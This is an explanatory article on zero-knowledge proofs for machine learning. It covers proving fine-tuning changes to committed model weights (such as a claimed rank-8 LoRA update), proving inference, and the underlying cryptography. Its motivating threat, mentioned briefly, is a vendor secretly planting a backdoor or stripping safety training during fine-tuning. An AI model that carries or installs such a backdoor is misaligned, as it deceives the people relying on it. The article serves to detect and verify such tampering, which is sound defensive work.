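# Zero-knowledge proofs of how a machine-learning model was changed, compared with proofs of its inference

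## Committed weights and what can be proved about them

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol that lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have studied these proofs since the 1980s. Over the past decade they have applied them to machine learning, under the name zkML, because companies usually keep their models secret but customers and regulators want evidence about them. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort this work into proofs of training, testing (measuring a model's accuracy) and inference (running a finished model on an input).

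Most of the tools prove inference, but a smaller, newer group of proofs covers changes made to a model after its original training. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Integrity* that whoever controls such a change can plant a backdoor, remove safety training or use poisoned data, and that outsiders who see only the finished model will have trouble noticing.

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies each output it receives from the previous layer by a number, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ, so its output is a_j = φ(Σ w_ij·a_i). The numbers w_ij are the weights, which are set by training. Together with the architecture (the wiring and the choice of φ), they determine the model's behaviour. Software stores them as matrices. GPT-2, a small early language model, has 124 million weights, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick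 has about 400 billion. Proof systems commonly treat the architecture as public and the weights as secret.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most organisations start with someone else's. The weights before the change are W0 (the base model), the weights after it are W* (the updated model), and the weight change is Δ = W* − W0. In ordinary fine-tuning, every entry of Δ can be non-zero. W* contains no record of how it was produced. Someone with access to the file could have edited the numbers by hand, and the result would have the same form.

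LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each original matrix W and trains two matrices B and A whose product is added to it, so that W' = W + BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. BA therefore has rank at most r, which means that all its rows are linear combinations of r rows. A typical attention matrix in GPT-2 is 768 × 768 and has 589,824 entries, while B and A for a rank-8 LoRA change to it have 12,288 in total.

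Suppose a lab develops a base model and publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. A vendor licenses the model, adapts it for hospitals and claims to have made only a rank-8 LoRA change to the attention matrices, which a language model uses to relate each word of a text to the others. An auditor must check this claim without seeing the adapted weights, because the vendor regards them as its main asset and will not hand them over. Shang and colleagues tested a similar case on GPT-2, which has 12 layers with four attention matrices each, giving 48 matrices to check.

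### Commitments, hashes and signatures

To commit to a message m, a party picks a random string r and publishes c = Com(m; r), the output of a public algorithm. To open the commitment, the party reveals m and r, and anyone can rerun the algorithm and check that the result matches c. A commitment scheme must be binding, meaning that nobody can find two different messages that open the same c, and hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about m. In the hospital case, binding stops the vendor from proving a fact about one set of weights and later presenting another set under the same commitment, while hiding keeps the weights secret.

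A plain cryptographic hash, like the 32-byte digest that software publishers put next to a download, is binding in the same practical sense. But it is not hiding, because the same input always gives the same digest, so anyone can test a guess. If the vendor had merely renamed a public model, a competitor could find out by hashing that model. Mixing a long random string into the input prevents this and makes the hash a simple commitment.

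Hashes have another limitation, which adding the random string does not fix. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a study of how to recognise related models, notes that hashes no longer match after any modification of the weights. Changing one number gives an unrelated digest, and so does an honest rank-8 adaptation, so the auditor learns only that the two files differ. Shang and colleagues apply this to the vendor's claim, noting that a 32-byte hash cannot distinguish a rank-8 update from an arbitrary one. A commitment alone cannot do so either, but it gives the vendor a fixed object to prove things about, and some schemes, especially polynomial commitments, are designed to make such proofs efficient.

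A digital signature shows who issued a string and that nobody has altered it since. If the vendor signs a declaration that it made only a rank-8 change, the auditor can hold the vendor liable but still has no evidence that the declaration is true. Song (2026) rejects signed receipts in *FlashProve-Next*, a system for proving the responses of commercial language models, because the signer is the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. The lab should still sign its commitment to W0, because the commitment alone does not show who made it.

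Committing to a large model is practical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to Llama 4 Maverick, and does so once per model. Clients download a commitment of 6.5 MB, or roughly one byte for every 60,000 weights. A commitment can also cover more than weights. Song's includes the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for picking each word. The provider remains free to change anything it leaves out of the commitment.

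### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

Every such proof concerns a relation, the exact condition that links a public statement to a secret witness, which only the prover knows. Formally, the relation is the set of (statement, witness) pairs that meet this condition. In many systems, the prover's software expresses it as a circuit of arithmetic operations that outputs zero for exactly those pairs. The prover must convince the verifier that it knows a witness that forms such a pair with the given statement.

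Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, state what this requires for a committed model. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that a cheating prover with a false statement succeeds only with negligible probability. The limit on that probability depends on the system. Song's default target is at most 2^−40, about one in a trillion, for a provider that may make up to 2^64 attempts to find a false proof that passes by chance.

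Plain soundness is too weak for claims about committed weights. A commitment is far shorter than the weights it fixes, so many different sets of weights must share each commitment, even though nobody can find two of them. Almost certainly, one of those sets lies within a rank-8 change of the base model. The statement "there exists a rank-8 adaptation that opens this commitment" is therefore true of practically any string. The auditor needs knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who gets a proof accepted must actually possess a valid witness. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) list it among the standard requirements in *ZKBoost*, a system for proving the training of decision-tree models, and Song also requires it. Binding then ensures that the weights in the witness are the ones the vendor committed to, since a vendor who possesses one opening cannot possess a second.

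A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Cryptographers make this precise with a simulator, an efficient algorithm that receives only the public statement and produces a fake transcript of the protocol. If no efficient test can distinguish fake transcripts from real ones, the real ones cannot contain usable information about the witness, because the simulator never had the witness. Zero-knowledge does not hide the statement itself, so an auditor who accepts the vendor's proof knows that the change has rank at most 8, and normally knows the architecture as well.

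A system can be sound without being zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) proves the inference of large language models bit for bit, but its main proof reveals to the verifier some values computed from the secret data. About 20,000 proofs from a closed model would leak its committed weights, so *Sable* describes its output as an auditor's proof for models with public weights.

The last of the usual requirements is succinctness, which means that the proof's length and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation being proved. Without it, a hospital would need hardware comparable to the vendor's to check the vendor's proof. A SNARK is a succinct proof that is also non-interactive, meaning that the prover sends a single message, which anyone can check later.

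The A in SNARK stands for argument, which cryptographers distinguish from a proof. *VeriLoRA*, a 2026 conference paper by Liao, Wang and colleagues on proving LoRA fine-tuning, gives the standard distinction that a proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, and only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The literature uses the word "proof" loosely. *VeriLoRA*'s own definition of an interactive proof considers only polynomial-time provers, as does the soundness definition of Shang and colleagues, so both systems are arguments in the strict sense. Systems with short commitments can hardly avoid this, because a prover with unlimited power could search for a second set of weights with the same commitment and so break the binding property that the other guarantees depend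 on.

### Four relations

The same notation can express four claims about a model's weights. Public items come before the semicolon and secret items after it. The random strings used for committing (r, r0, r* and rD) are always secret.

```
R_inference  = { (C, x, y ; W, r) :
                 C = Com(W; r),  y = f_W(x) }

R_difference = { (C0, C*, F ; W0, W*, r0, r*) :
                 C0 = Com(W0; r0),  C* = Com(W*; r*),
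                 W* − W0 ∈ F }

R_training   = { (C0, C*, CD, T ; W0, W*, D, r0, r*, rD) :
                 C0 = Com(W0; r0),  C* = Com(W*; r*),  CD = Com(D; rD),
                 W* = T(W0, D) }

R_descent    = { (C0, C*, H ; W0, W*, h, r0, r*) :
                 C0 = Com(W0; r0),  C* = Com(W*; r*),
                 h ∈ H,  W* = h(W0) }
```

In the inference relation, f_W is the function that the network computes with weights W. The verifier sees the commitment, the input and the output, while the weights and all intermediate values stay hidden. An inference proof lets the vendor show that a particular summary of a patient's notes came from the model behind C*. This requires the commitment. Peng and colleagues introduce inference proofs through a simpler relation with a public input and output and secret weights, but no commitment. Read literally, that relation holds for any weights that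 give that output on that input, so proofs of it can't establish that a thousand answers came from the same model. Even with a commitment, the inference relation contains neither W0 nor Δ, so inference proofs don't cover updates to the model.

The difference relation comes from Shang and colleagues, and F in it is the set of weight changes that the auditor allows. For the hospital vendor, F contains every Δ that has rank at most 8 in each attention matrix and is exactly zero everywhere else, because the vendor said it changed only the attention matrices. Shang and colleagues applied a looser policy to GPT-2 that let the other parts of the model change slightly. The verifier sees both commitments and F, while both sets of weights and the change itself stay hidden. The vendor needs r0, the random string behind C0, as a secret input, so the lab has to give it r0 along with the base weights.

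The condition on Δ does not depend on how Δ was produced. A vendor that ran LoRA on hospital records and a vendor that wrote B and A by hand to plant a backdoor can both satisfy the difference relation. The auditor can therefore use the difference relation to check the "rank-8" part of the vendor's claim, but needs the training relation to check that the vendor used LoRA. Here T is a completely specified procedure, including the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of the examples, and D is the training data. The verifier sees T and the three commitments, but not the weights, the data or any intermediate step. Melissaris and colleagues write their relation for decision trees in this form, without a starting model. Liao and colleagues apply the idea to LoRA, proving the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter update at each step.

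"Proof of training" originally meant a proof that a committed model resulted from running a declared learning algorithm on a committed dataset (Garg and colleagues, 2023), but the label is also used for weaker claims. *zkLLMPoT*, for example, proves that a committed model reaches a stated score on test sequences that the auditor picks after the commitment. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the original claim. In the notation above, *zkLLMPoT* proves an inference relation with a score attached.

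Descent is the loosest of the four. H is a public list of permitted ways to derive one model from another, such as fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights or storing them at lower precision. The particular derivation, h, and both sets of weights stay secret, so the verifier sees only the two commitments and H. If H allowed any operation at all, every model would descend from every other model of the same shape, since one can always add the difference between them: W* = W0 + (W* − W0). A usable proof of descent must therefore restrict the change, the procedure or the data. *ZKPROV* (2025), for example, proves that committed weight differences lead from a base model to the fine-tuned one, layer by layer, and ties them to a dataset that an outside authority has certified.

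### Who trusts whom, and for what

The auditor trusts that the lab committed to the real base model and that this model is worth starting from. Shang and colleagues make both assumptions when they call the provider of W0 trusted. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also assumes that someone has correctly computed the commitment to the correct weights. If the lab put a backdoor into W0, the vendor's proof would still verify and the backdoor would reach the hospitals.

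Shang and colleagues assume an untrusted vendor that has full access to W0 and may poison the data, fine-tune with malicious intent or alter the weights directly. Soundness must hold against all of these attacks.

The auditor is only partly trusted. It chooses F, because a vendor that wrote its own policy could allow itself anything. The hospitals trust the auditor to choose sensibly and report the outcome truthfully, but the vendor does not trust it with the weights. Liang and colleagues call this kind of auditor semi-honest, meaning that it follows the procedure and reports correctly but may try to recover the weights from whatever it receives. Song asks for a stronger guarantee, that zero-knowledge hold against anyone who gets a copy of the proof, because people forward proofs to one another.

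Some assumptions concern none of the three parties. Certain commitment schemes need public parameters that somebody must generate honestly, and every scheme depends on some mathematical problem being hard to solve. The hospitals also need a reason to think that the model on their servers is the one behind C*. An inference proof against C* would provide one, but a difference proof does not.

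## The cryptographic tools for proving facts about hidden weights

The hospital vendor's software stores weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and are rounded after almost every operation. Proof systems work in a finite field, usually the integers from 0 to p − 1 with addition and multiplication modulo a prime p. So the vendor must convert W0 and W* into field elements before committing to them.

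### Encoding weights as integers

The standard conversion is fixed-point encoding, in which the prover multiplies each weight by a fixed scale and rounds the result to an integer. With a scale of 16, a weight of 0.3 becomes 5 (which stands for 0.3125) and 0.5 becomes 8. A negative integer −n is represented as p − n. In a toy field with p = 97, a weight of −0.3 becomes −5, which is represented as 92.

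Addition needs no extra step, but multiplication also multiplies the scales, so 5 × 8 = 40 stands for 40/256, and the prover has to divide by 16 and round to return to the original scale. A finite field has no rounding, and its division gives a different result. Modulo 97, 40 divided by 16 is 51, because 51 × 16 = 816, which leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 97. The prover therefore supplies the rounded answer q and a remainder e, and proves that 40 + 8 = 16q + e with e between 0 and 15. Adding 8, half of 16, makes the result round to the nearest integer. The correct values are q = 3 and e = 0.

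But the proof establishes this equation only modulo 97, and q = 9 with e = 1 also satisfies it, since 16 × 9 + 1 = 145 = 97 + 48. A dishonest prover could use this to triple the result. Bounding q as well prevents this. If q is at most 5, the right-hand side is at most 95 and cannot wrap around, so only the honest solution remains.

Real systems have the same problem with larger numbers. *Sable* uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because numbers of that size fit in one machine word, which makes the prover fast. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can already reach a quarter of that prime, so *Sable* attaches integer bounds to every equation. Earlier systems such as zkLLM use primes of about 255 bits, which are large enough to hold any intermediate value but make each operation slower.

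The proof then applies to the rounded model. On a standard test text, *Sable*'s integer version of the language model Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. A provider that proves facts about the integer version therefore has to serve that version.

Rounding also interferes with claims about the weight change. The matrix [[0.3, 0.6], [0.6, 1.2]] has rank 1, since its second row is twice its first, but rounding it to whole numbers gives [[0, 1], [1, 1]], which has rank 2. If the vendor rounds W0 and W* separately, a true rank-8 update will probably fail a rank-8 test. The vendor can avoid this by rounding the LoRA matrices B and A instead, and adding their exact integer product to W0 at a matching scale.

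### Committing to the encoded weights

The simplest way to commit to a long list is a Merkle tree. The prover hashes each weight together with a random string, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one 32-byte root remains. To open one weight, the prover reveals that weight and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. For GPT-2's 124 million weights, the path has 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

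A Merkle tree is poorly suited to proving claims about all the weights together. If a vendor secretly altered one weight of GPT-2, a check of 1,000 random leaves would miss the change more than 99.999% of the time, and opening every leaf would reveal the model.

In a polynomial commitment scheme, the prover treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial f, or as its values at certain points, and commits to f. The verifier later picks a point x, and the prover returns f(x) with a short proof that the value is right. Liao and colleagues call such a scheme binding if no efficient prover can open one commitment to two different values at the same point. Changing a single weight changes f(x) at almost every x.

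KZG, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010, has the smallest commitments. Somebody picks a secret number τ, publishes encodings of 1, τ, τ² and so on as points on an elliptic curve, and destroys τ. The commitment to a polynomial f is the encoding of f(τ), which anyone who knows f can compute from the published points. To prove that f(x) = y, the prover shows that f(X) − y is divisible by X − x. The commitment and the opening each take 48 bytes on a commonly used curve, however large the model. Anyone who kept τ could open any commitment to any value, so groups usually generate τ jointly in a ceremony, which is safe if at least one participant destroys its share.

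Hyrax needs no secret setup. The prover arranges the weights in a matrix and commits to each row using public random points on an elliptic curve. The size of the commitment grows with the square root of the number of weights and is about 260 KB for GPT-2. The verifier's work grows at the same rate.

Hash-based schemes combine a Merkle tree with an error-correcting code. The prover treats n weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at 2n points and builds the tree over those 2n values. Two different polynomials with n coefficients agree at fewer than n points, so altering one weight changes more than half of the leaves, and random openings catch it quickly. The prover could still fill the tree with numbers that don't come from any such polynomial. To rule this out, the verifier sends a random number, which the prover uses to combine the list into one half as long. The prover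 commits to the shorter list and repeats the process until one number remains, and the verifier spot-checks every halving. In BaseFold, the scheme that *Sable* uses, the last number also gives the value of f at the point the verifier asked for. *Sable* opens each column of weights at 153 random places per proof.

| Scheme | Setup | Commitment to 124 million weights | One opening | Against a quantum computer |
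|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree | Public hash function | 32 bytes | About 900 bytes, for one weight | Probably safe |
| KZG | Secret that somebody must destroy | 48 bytes | 48 bytes | Binding fails |
| Hyrax | Public random curve points | About 260 KB | About 1 KB in the most compact variant | Binding fails |
| Hash-based polynomial commitment | Public hash function | 32 bytes or more | Roughly 100 KB to a few MB | Probably safe |

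Whole proofs are larger than single openings. Help Net Security gives 18.78 MB per request for FlashProve, which uses a hash-based scheme.

KZG and Hyrax depend on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could do. Someone with such a computer could open an old commitment to different weights, although the original weights would stay secret in schemes that mix in enough randomness, as Hyrax does. This matters for a lab that publishes a commitment to W0 now and expects auditors to use it for fifteen years. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these do not affect the US post-quantum cryptography standards. The companies did not name the weak schemes, so it is unclear whether the curves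 behind KZG and Hyrax are among them. One of the unaffected standards is a signature scheme that, like hash-based commitments, depends only on hash functions. Hash-based commitments look safer for long-term use, despite their larger proofs.

### Why one random test is enough

The vendor's claims can be written as equations between very large arrays of numbers. Checking every entry would take as long as the original computation and would reveal the weights. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma lets the verifier check one random point instead. Let f be a non-zero polynomial of total degree d over a field F, in any number of variables. If the verifier picks each coordinate at random from a finite subset S of F, the probability that f equals zero at that point is at most d/|S|. With one variable, this follows from the fact that f has at most d roots.

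The verifier tests whether two polynomials are equal by applying the lemma to their difference. Two different polynomials of degree one million over a 255-bit field agree at a random point with probability about 2^−235. An auditor can therefore check whether two committed matrices are identical by having the vendor open both commitments at a single random point.

Freivalds used the same idea in 1979 to check matrix products, which make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. To test whether AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For 768 × 768 matrices, this takes 1.8 million multiplications, while recomputing AB by the schoolbook method takes 453 million.

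The test works like this modulo 97:

```
A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]    B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]    r = (10, 3)

AB    = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]
Br    = (5·10 + 6·3,  7·10 + 8·3)   = (68, 94)
A(Br) = (68 + 2·94,  3·68 + 4·94)   = (256, 580) = (62, 95) mod 97

C  = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]:   Cr  = (256, 580) = (62, 95)   accept
C' = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]:   C'r = (256, 583) = (62, 1)    reject
```

C' differs from the true product by 1 in its last entry, so C'r differs from ABr by the second coordinate of r. The test misses the error only if that coordinate is 0, which happens for one vector in 97, or about 1% of the time. No other error is more likely to pass, since each entry of (AB − C)r is a polynomial of degree 1 in r and the lemma bounds the chance at 1/|F|. The verifier can cut the chance to one in 9,409 by repeating the test with a second random vector, or reduce it by using a bigger field.

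Freivalds' test requires the verifier to hold all three matrices, but the auditor is not allowed to see the weights. The auditor therefore needs a version of the test whose final step can be checked with a polynomial commitment.

### Multilinear extensions and sumcheck

That version starts by turning a matrix into a polynomial. Write the row and column numbers in binary, so that a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix becomes a function of 20 bits. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable and agrees with this function at every string of bits. This is the function's multilinear extension, which for a function f of n bits has the formula

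```
f~(r) = Σ over x in {0,1}^n of  f(x) · eq(r, x)
eq(r, x) = Π over j of  ( r_j·x_j + (1 − r_j)(1 − x_j) )
```

The factor eq(r, x) is 1 when r = x and 0 at every other string of bits. The coordinates of r can be any field elements, so the verifier can test at random points. In the example, with x for the row bit and y for the column bit, the extension of A is A~(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y. Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives the entries 1, 2, 3 and 4. Likewise, B~(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z and C~(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz.

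The matrix product then becomes an equation that holds at every point (u, v) over the field: C~(u, v) equals the sum of A~(u, k) · B~(k, v) over all bit strings k. The verifier picks u and v at random, and the prover must show that the sum equals C~(u, v). Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the sumcheck protocol for such sums around 1990, and Thaler adapted it to matrix products in 2013.

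For the 2 × 2 example k is a single bit, so the protocol has one round. Suppose the verifier picks u = 5 and v = 2. Then C~(5, 2) = 185, which is 88 modulo 97. The prover sends the polynomial inside the sum with the bit k replaced by a variable X:

```
g(X) = A~(5, X) · B~(X, 2) = (11 + X)(7 + 2X) = 77 + 29X + 2X²
```

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 77 + 108 = 185, which is 88 modulo 97, as it should be. It then picks a random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 225, which is 31 modulo 97. It checks that the prover sent the right g by comparing this with A~(5, 4) · B~(4, 2) = 15 × 15 = 225.

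If the prover had claimed the altered product C', the verifier would have started from 1 instead of 88. The true quadratic g does not match that total, so the prover would have to send a false one, which would agree with g at no more than 2 of the 97 points.

GPT-2's attention matrices need ten rounds, because padding them with zeros from 768 to 1,024 rows and columns gives the summation index k 10 bits, k1 to k10. In the first round the prover keeps k1 as a variable X, sums over all 512 settings of the other nine bits, and sends the resulting quadratic g1 as three numbers. The verifier checks that g1(0) + g1(1) equals the claimed total, replies with a random number s1, and takes g1(s1) as the new total. In the second round the prover replaces k1 with s1, keeps k2 as the variable, and sums over the remaining eight bits. Each round removes one bit, and after the last the verifier needs only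 A~(u, s) · B~(s, v), where s = (s1, …, s10).

These are single values of committed polynomials, and the prover opens the commitments at those points. If B holds the secret weights, the verifier learns one value that depends on all of them and never sees the matrix. The protocol also adds little computation or communication. Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* reports timings for Thaler's version on 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The ordinary multiplication took 2.17 seconds, proving it added 0.03 seconds, and the prover and verifier exchanged 264 bytes. The verifier in that test spent 0.09 seconds because it read the matrices itself.

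With n rounds of polynomials of degree d, the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most nd/|F|, or 20/|F| for ten rounds of quadratics. In a 31-bit field, that is roughly one in 100 million, which is too high for reasons explained below. *Sable* therefore draws its random numbers from a larger field of about 2^124 elements and keeps the data in the small field, where arithmetic is faster.

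Plain sumcheck is not zero-knowledge, as Liao and colleagues point out, because the prover reveals values computed from the secret data. The usual remedy is to add random masks to the polynomials and use commitments that hide the opened values. This now adds little proving overhead. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, puts it at about 3% for VEIL, a tool from Succinct that adds zero-knowledge to hash-based systems.

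A prover can cover a whole network by chaining sumchecks. Each one reduces a claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output, and so on back to the data that the prover committed to. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published this idea in 2008 as the GKR protocol. Peng and colleagues note that it suits neural networks because they are already layered. It also saves work because the prover does not have to commit to the values between layers.

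### Lookup arguments

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but the non-linear function φ in each unit is harder to prove, as are the bounds on q and e from the rounding step. An older method splits each number into bits and proves that each bit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, but this adds a committed value for every bit of every number. Most recent systems use lookup arguments, in which the prover shows that each of its secret values appears in a fixed public table of permitted values. For a range check, the table lists the integers from 0 to 15. For φ, it holds all pairs (x, φ(x)) over the allowed inputs, with each pair merged into a single number, x + β·φ(x), using a random number β from the verifier.

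LogUp, a method by Haböck (2022), proves membership with fractions. If a_1, …, a_N are the secret values and m_v counts how often the table entry v occurs among them, then

```
Σ over i of 1/(Z − a_i)  =  Σ over table entries v of m_v/(Z − v)
```

Suppose the remainders are 3, 3 and 14. The left side is 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 14), and the right side equals it when m_3 = 2, m_14 = 1 and all other counts are 0. If a dishonest prover used 24 as a remainder, the left side would contain the term 1/(Z − 24), which no choice of counts could match because the table has no entry 24.

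In Liao and colleagues' version, the prover first commits to its values and the counts. The verifier then sends a random number to replace Z, and the prover commits to the fractions and runs a sumcheck to show that the two sides of the equation are equal. Liao and colleagues use lookups for the gradients in LoRA training as well as for the model's ordinary computation.

LogUp can miss bad values if the number of lookups reaches the size of the field, and large models need that many. In a field with p elements, p copies of the same bad value add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero, so the check in the toy field would miss 97 copies of the remainder 24. In *Sable*, a proof for one sequence of 16,384 word-pieces through Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times the field's prime. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2^30, each with its own counts.

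The prover's work also grows with the size of the table. Checking that a number is below 2^24 with a single lookup would need a table of 16.8 million entries, but the prover can write the number as 4,096h + l and look up h and l in a table of 4,096 entries. Proofs that a weight change is small rely on range checks of this kind.

The committed weights need a range check as well. *Sable*'s soundness theorem assumes that every weight lies between −127 and 127, because otherwise the sums could wrap around the prime. Anyone can check this directly when the weights are public, but a provider with secret weights would have to supply a range proof once for each model it commits to.

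### Recursion and folding

The lookups are only part of the prover's work. For the same sequence, *Sable*'s prover commits to about 600 billion intermediate values, which do not fit in the memory of one machine, and proofs of fine-tuning repeat this kind of computation at every training step. Provers therefore split the work into pieces, then combine the proofs of those pieces so that the verifier does not have to check thousands of them separately.

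In recursion, the prover writes the verifier of an inner proof as a circuit, then proves that it knows an inner proof the verifier accepts. The outer proof can be much shorter than the inner one, and if it is zero-knowledge, it also hides whatever the inner one would have leaked. The work needed to produce the outer proof depends on how much work the inner verifier does. This is a burden for hash-based systems, whose verifiers mostly compute hashes. *Sable* cut its verifier from 17.8 million to 4.2 million hash calls for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, in preparation for a recursive layer that is not yet complete.

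*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses recursion for networks of matrix operations. For M operations on n × n matrices, the prover's work grows with M·n², while proof size and verification time grow only with the logarithm of M·n. The recursive step also hides the network's architecture.

Folding combines claims, even thousands of them, so that the prover only has to prove one at the end. Suppose the prover has two secret vectors, w1 and w2, and must show that Kw1 and Kw2 are both zero for a public matrix K. The verifier picks a random ρ, and the prover now only has to show that K(w1 + ρ·w2) is zero. If either original claim is false, the combined claim is true for at most one value of ρ. When claims involve products of secret values, combining them creates cross terms, which Nova, a folding scheme by Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla (2022), collects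 in an extra error vector. Folding suits fine-tuning because every step runs the same computation on new numbers.

In a folding scheme, the verifier has to combine the commitments in the same way as the prover combines the committed vectors. Elliptic-curve commitments allow this, because the commitment to w1 plus ρ times the commitment to w2 is a commitment to w1 + ρ·w2. Merkle roots don't combine like this, so folding that resists quantum computers needs other constructions.

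### Replacing the verifier's random numbers with a hash

In all of these protocols, the verifier must reply to the prover with random challenges. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to make such protocols non-interactive. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the statement and everything it has sent so far. Nobody can predict or steer the output of a good hash, so the challenge works as well as a random one, and anyone can recompute it later.

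The vendor must state the product C before it learns the test vector. If it knew in advance that the vector would be r = (10, 3), it could replace the last row (43, 50) with (46, 40). Since 46 × 10 + 40 × 3 = 580 = 43 × 10 + 50 × 3, the false matrix would pass Freivalds' test. A challenge protects only against choices that the prover made before seeing it, so each hash must cover every earlier commitment and message. This requirement also slows provers down. *zkComposer* (2026) notes that the proof of one layer cannot start until the proofs of all earlier layers are complete, because its first challenge depends on them.

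Programmers often leave out values that should be hashed to produce the challenges. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik describe six proof systems with this flaw. A dishonest prover could compute the challenges first, then solve an equation for the missing value and produce a proof that the verifier would accept, even for an impossible statement such as the existence of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Sheoran and Wik partly blame academic papers, which usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to decide what to hash.

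Even when implemented correctly, Fiat–Shamir lets the prover retry in private. A prover that lies to a live verifier gets one chance, and the verifier notices if it fails. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover can change some harmless part of its message, such as the random string in a commitment, and hash again until it gets a challenge that its false claim passes. In the field of 97 elements, a false product passes Freivalds' test for one vector in 97, so the prover needs about 97 attempts. An error probability of 2^−40 would be small enough against a live auditor, but a single graphics card can compute 2^40 simple hashes within minutes.

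A cheating prover that makes Q attempts succeeds with probability at most about Q times the error of one attempt, so Song's target of 2^−40 after 2^64 attempts requires an error of about 2^−104 per attempt. *Sable* states an error of 2^−103, which relies partly on a puzzle that makes each attempt at one step take about 2^30 hashes.

Protocols with many rounds need a stricter error analysis when they use Fiat–Shamir. Suppose a protocol has ten tests in a row, with a fresh message from the prover before each and a 1% chance of passing each one falsely. With a live verifier, a cheating prover would pass all ten with probability 10^−20. With Fiat–Shamir, it can vary its first message until the first test passes, which takes about 100 attempts, then keep that message and do the same for each later test, for a total of about 1,000 attempts. *Sable* and similar systems therefore state their error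 round by round.

These estimates treat the hash as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs nobody can know without querying it. A real hash function is a program that a circuit can run. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this to break Fiat–Shamir for a standard GKR-based proof system. Because the prover commits only to the circuit's inputs, they could design a circuit that computes its own future challenge and adjusts its values so that a false output passes at that challenge. They showed how to build such a circuit for any hash function. They also showed that, for any circuit and any desired output, one can build a second circuit that computes the same function and has an accepting proof of that output, even if the output is false.

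The attack does not affect the interactive protocol. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a computer-checked soundness argument for the interactive version and, citing the attack, leaves Fiat–Shamir out of its analysis. The attack also needs a circuit designed for the purpose, and an ordinary neural-network circuit doesn't contain the hash. Still, the attack shows that a soundness bound in the random-oracle model, such as *Sable*'s, cannot rule out every attack on a real system.

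In the hospital case, the danger is a vendor that supplies both the circuit and the proof. Testing the circuit on examples would not help, since a malicious circuit gives the right answers whenever anyone runs it. The auditor should generate the circuit from the published architecture and the policy F, or at least read the vendor's circuit. Recursive proofs need more care because their circuits contain the verifier's hash by design.

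An auditor who checks a single vendor can also avoid Fiat–Shamir by sending its own random challenges. This removes both the private retries and the 2025 attack, and an error of 2^−40 is then enough. However, the transcript can't serve as proof to anyone else, because the vendor and auditor could have chosen the challenges together to make a false proof pass. The hospitals would therefore have to trust the auditor.

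## What proofs of inference certify

With these tools, the hospital vendor can prove the inference relation y = f_W(x) for committed weights W, an input x and an output y. For a language model, this equation covers only part of how a reply is generated. The network takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A separate rule picks one token from the scores, the software appends it to the sequence, and the network runs again until another rule ends the reply. A vendor could compute f_W correctly and still break either rule, for instance by cutting replies short to save computing time.

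The definition in *Sable* covers the whole reply. With a hiding commitment in place of *Sable*'s plain one, it is:

```
R_reply = { (C, policy, x, y, n ; W, r) :
            C = Com(W; r),
            seed = Hash(n, C, x, policy),
            for t = 1, …, G:
               y_t = Pick( F_W(x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), policy, seed, t ),
            no y_t with t < G is a stop token,
            y_G is a stop token, or G is the maximum length }
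```

F_W is the network, which produces the scores, and G is the length of the reply. The policy contains the maximum length, the tokens that end a reply, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero, Pick takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random, using numbers derived from the seed. With the request, the client sends its own random number, n, so the server can't choose the randomness. Without the last two conditions, a valid reply cut off after ten words would still count as valid.

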